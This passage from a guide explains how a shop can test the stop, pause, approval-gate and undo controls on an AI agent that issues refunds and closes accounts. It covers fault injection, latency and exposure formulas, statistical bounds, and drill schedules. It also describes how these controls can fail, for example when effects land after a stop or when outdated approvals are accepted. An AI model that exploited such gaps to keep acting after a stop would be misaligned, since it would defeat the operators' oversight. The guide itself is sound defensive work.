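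| Just after a commit point | The effect exists once, and resuming doesn't repeat it | The effect exists once, and the harness flags it if it breaks the new rule | The effect exists once, and the harness lists it for a possible undo |
| Verify | The remaining checks wait, then run | The harness checks finished accounts against the plan in force when it closed them | Unchecked accounts stay on the list, and no repair starts without approval |

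A signal can also arrive after the gate has released a refund but before the provider has accepted it. The refund may then go through or not, provided the screen shows "stopping" until the harness has confirmed whether the refund went through.

Two control runs check that the tests work. The first switches off the gate, and the forbidden refund should then go through. If it doesn't, the test can't detect a failure. The second runs the job without interruption to check that it finishes, since an agent that never does anything would pass every stop test.

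### Why the agent's log is not enough

*Idempotency Is Not Recovery* reports an experiment that injected ten kinds of fault into software that carries out agents' actions, and checked the results against a separate record at the target system. In 200 trials with a crash or a repeated request, three simpler versions of the software each repeated the effect 117 times, and the full version never did. Another version still had protection against duplicates but didn't query the target after a crash. It repeated nothing, so it would have passed a test that counted only duplicates, but in all 100 trials where the crash came after the effect, it couldn't determine whether the action had happened.

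Test results also depend on which actions are tested. When a reply went missing, the simpler versions repeated all 33 alerts and ticket updates but none of the 17 changes to a case's status. The target rejected the repeated status changes because the status had already changed. Deactivating an account may work the same way, so a shop that tested only deactivations could find no duplicates and still pay refunds twice.

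A tool can also report success when it has changed nothing. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) injected this fault and three others into simulated retail and airline tasks. In 44 runs, the agent relied on the false information and evidence against it appeared at some point. That evidence appeared before the agent first used the information in 17 of these runs, and afterwards in the other 27. The shop should therefore have the test system reply "accepted" without paying a refund, and check that the harness detects this before it releases the email. Automated analysis of agents' logs was also unreliable at locating the first mistake in the study, which is another reason to take times from the target systems.

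### Four faults to add

| Fault | How to cause it | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| Lost connection | Let the provider accept a refund, then drop its reply. In another run, drop the request | The refund stays "unknown" and its email waits until a lookup settles the matter. The customer ends up with exactly one refund |
| Absent approver | Have the manager and deputy ignore a request, then click "approve" after it expires | The reminder and the deputy's copy go out, and no action runs |
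| Restarted process | Kill the harness during a refund and start it again | The customer gets no second refund, and a paused or cancelled job stays that way |
| Second interruption | Cancel the undo of batch 7 after 5 of its 12 reactivations | No further reversal lands, and a restarted undo charges no card twice |

Ready-made fault injectors may not test the most dangerous kind of lost connection, in which the tool runs but its response never arrives. The injector in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) selects 20% of tool calls for a fault by default, but a selected call that never recovers from its fault never runs. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) likewise returns an error without running the tool when it classes the fault as recoverable. These faults wouldn't expose a harness that assumes every error means the tool didn't run.

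A full disk is worth testing too. When the full version in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* had trouble saving its evidence, it left 75 of 100 actions unresolved instead of marking them complete. That is safer for refunds, but somebody then has to settle each unresolved action.

### What to measure

| Measure | How to calculate it | What the shop should expect |
|---|---|---|
| Stop latency | Time from pressing the button to the last effect landing | A few seconds, judged by the slowest run |
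| Effects after the stop | Effects that land after the screen reads "paused" or "cancelled" | 0 |
| Duplicates after resumption | Effects beyond the first for the same intended change | 0 |
| Outdated approvals refused | Refusals divided by attempts to use an outdated approval | 100%, with valid approvals still working |
| Share of effects reversed | Effects confirmed as reversed divided by those the manager wanted reversed | A separate figure for each type of effect |
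| Dangerous requests caught | Planted dangerous requests refused divided by all those planted | A figure for each reviewer, next to the share of harmless requests refused |

The tester should measure stop latency while the agent is working at full speed, since an idle agent stops instantly. They should count duplicate actions by customer and purpose rather than by idempotency key, because a faulty retry may change the key. They should also report the share of actions reversed separately for each type of action, because a combined figure hides the differences between types. For example, if the shop restores all 20 accounts in a batch but can't recall any of its 20 emails, the combined figure is 50%.

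For the last measure, the shop can plant requests using dummy accounts, as Anthropic did. With only a few a year, the results will be too rough to rank reviewers, but they can show that someone approves everything.

### How many accounts a late stop affects

Stop latency leaves out the time before anyone decides to stop. The total damage depends on both:

accounts affected = speed × (time to notice + time to deliver the stop) + actions in flight

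Actions in flight are requests that the harness has already sent and can't recall. Suppose an agent closes 2 accounts a second, the manager needs 15 seconds to notice a fault, the stop signal takes 1 second to arrive, and 4 actions are in flight, each for a different account. Then the fault affects 2 × (15 + 1) + 4 = 36 accounts.

Thirty of those 36 come from the time she takes to notice, so a faster stop button would help little. A gate after every 20 accounts caps the number at 20. The agent reaches the gate after 10 seconds, before she has noticed anything, and waits. But if she releases the next batch without checking the first, the cap rises to 40.

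At the same speed, the agent would have time to close 3,600 accounts, three times the number in the whole job, during the 30 minutes that OpenAI gives its staff to rule out a false alarm. The harness therefore has to hold a fast agent automatically while people decide.

Financial firms already work under rules of this kind. In the UK, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), published by the financial regulator, the FCA, requires automated trading systems to switch themselves off after a set number of repeated executions and stay off until a designated person turns them back on. Alerts must appear within five seconds of the event. If an alert that fast automatically paused the shop's agent, the total would be 2 × (5 + 1) + 4 = 16 accounts.

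### How much a clean test proves

If a stop fails with probability *p* each time, the chance of *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

If 300 trials all pass, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. If the true rate were any higher, 300 trials would all pass less than 5% of the time. Khan gives 1.3% for the same count because that calculation uses a two-sided interval and a different approximation. Running each of the 33 cases once gives much weaker evidence. Even if the cases were interchangeable, 33 passes would rule out only failure rates above about 9%.

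If the shop stops its agents 20 times a year, even a 1% failure rate would mean about an 18% chance of at least one failed stop that year.

Independence is the hardest condition to meet. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* reports 7,513 trials on each of two operating systems, but the trials reuse only 24 cases, and the paper warns against counting them as thousands of separate pieces of evidence. Refunding the same dummy customer 300 times mostly repeats one test. The shop should vary the action, the exact moment of the signal, the number of parallel calls and the position in the batch. The paper also set aside 500 trials per operating system because nothing proved that the planned fault had occurred.

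Medical researchers face the same problem when a trial finds no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied, and for how long. Similarly, the shop's finding of "no duplicate refunds" means little if nobody checked the provider's records, or if someone checked them before a delayed retry could arrive.

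Even a well-run test covers only the conditions it included. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) based its faults on public GitHub material, which reflects what people choose to report, so it describes the result as a stress test rather than a basis for certification. The 1% bound likewise doesn't cover kinds of failure that nobody injected. But one failure is enough to reject the system until someone finds and fixes the cause.

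### When to repeat the tests

The FCA rules require trading firms to review their systems every year. The review must test whether their controls, including the one that cancels all outstanding orders, can cope with twice the highest volume of the past six months. Firms must also test periodically whether staff with enough authority can reach each other outside trading hours. *Weathering the Unexpected*, a 2012 article about Google's disaster drills, describes a company-wide exercise lasting several days each year, but recommends testing routine failures continuously.

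Neither schedule was designed for agents, but the shop can adapt them. It could run the 33 cases and the restart test automatically every night on the test copy. Before a large job, it could pause and cancel a small batch of dummy accounts in the live system, and call the person on duty. An unannounced drill every three months could test the staff, and a yearly one could run at twice the usual peak speed and include a full undo.

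Some changes shouldn't wait for the next scheduled test:

| Change | What to rerun |
|---|---|
| A new version of the framework or gate | Every case |
| A new or altered tool | Every case that involves that tool, and the lost connection |
| A new model or prompt | Every case in the "act" step, since the model may request more calls in parallel |
| A change in the payment provider's system | The refund's commit-point cases, and the lost connection |
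| Larger batches or a faster agent | Stop latency and the exposure calculation |
| A new manager, deputy or phone number | The absent-approver drill |

The FCA rules similarly require new tests when a firm's own system changes substantially, and when the exchange it trades on makes a material change. Firms must also record what changed, when, who changed it and who approved it. The shop needs such a record to know which tests are due. It still needs the nightly run, because a provider may change its system without telling anyone.

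Drills find problems that software tests can't. Google keeps key staff out of its exercises. In one simulated earthquake, the system for tracking approvals moved to another site, but all the critical approvers were at the headquarters that the exercise had cut off. Only they could change the list of approvers. In the first drill of the emergency communications plan, only one person found the plan and joined the right call. In the next drill, more than 100 people found it and called in, but the line could hold only 40. The shop should check that its manager and deputy don't depend on the same office network, and that someone else can replace them both.

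These exercises are risky. Google's have caused accidental outages and lost revenue, so each test needs a written plan for reversing it. A test copy is the safest place to start, but its settings may differ from the live system's, so the shop also needs dummy accounts on the live system. Google lets a team skip a test it already knows its service would fail, but it counts the service as having failed, and a service can pass only by taking the test.
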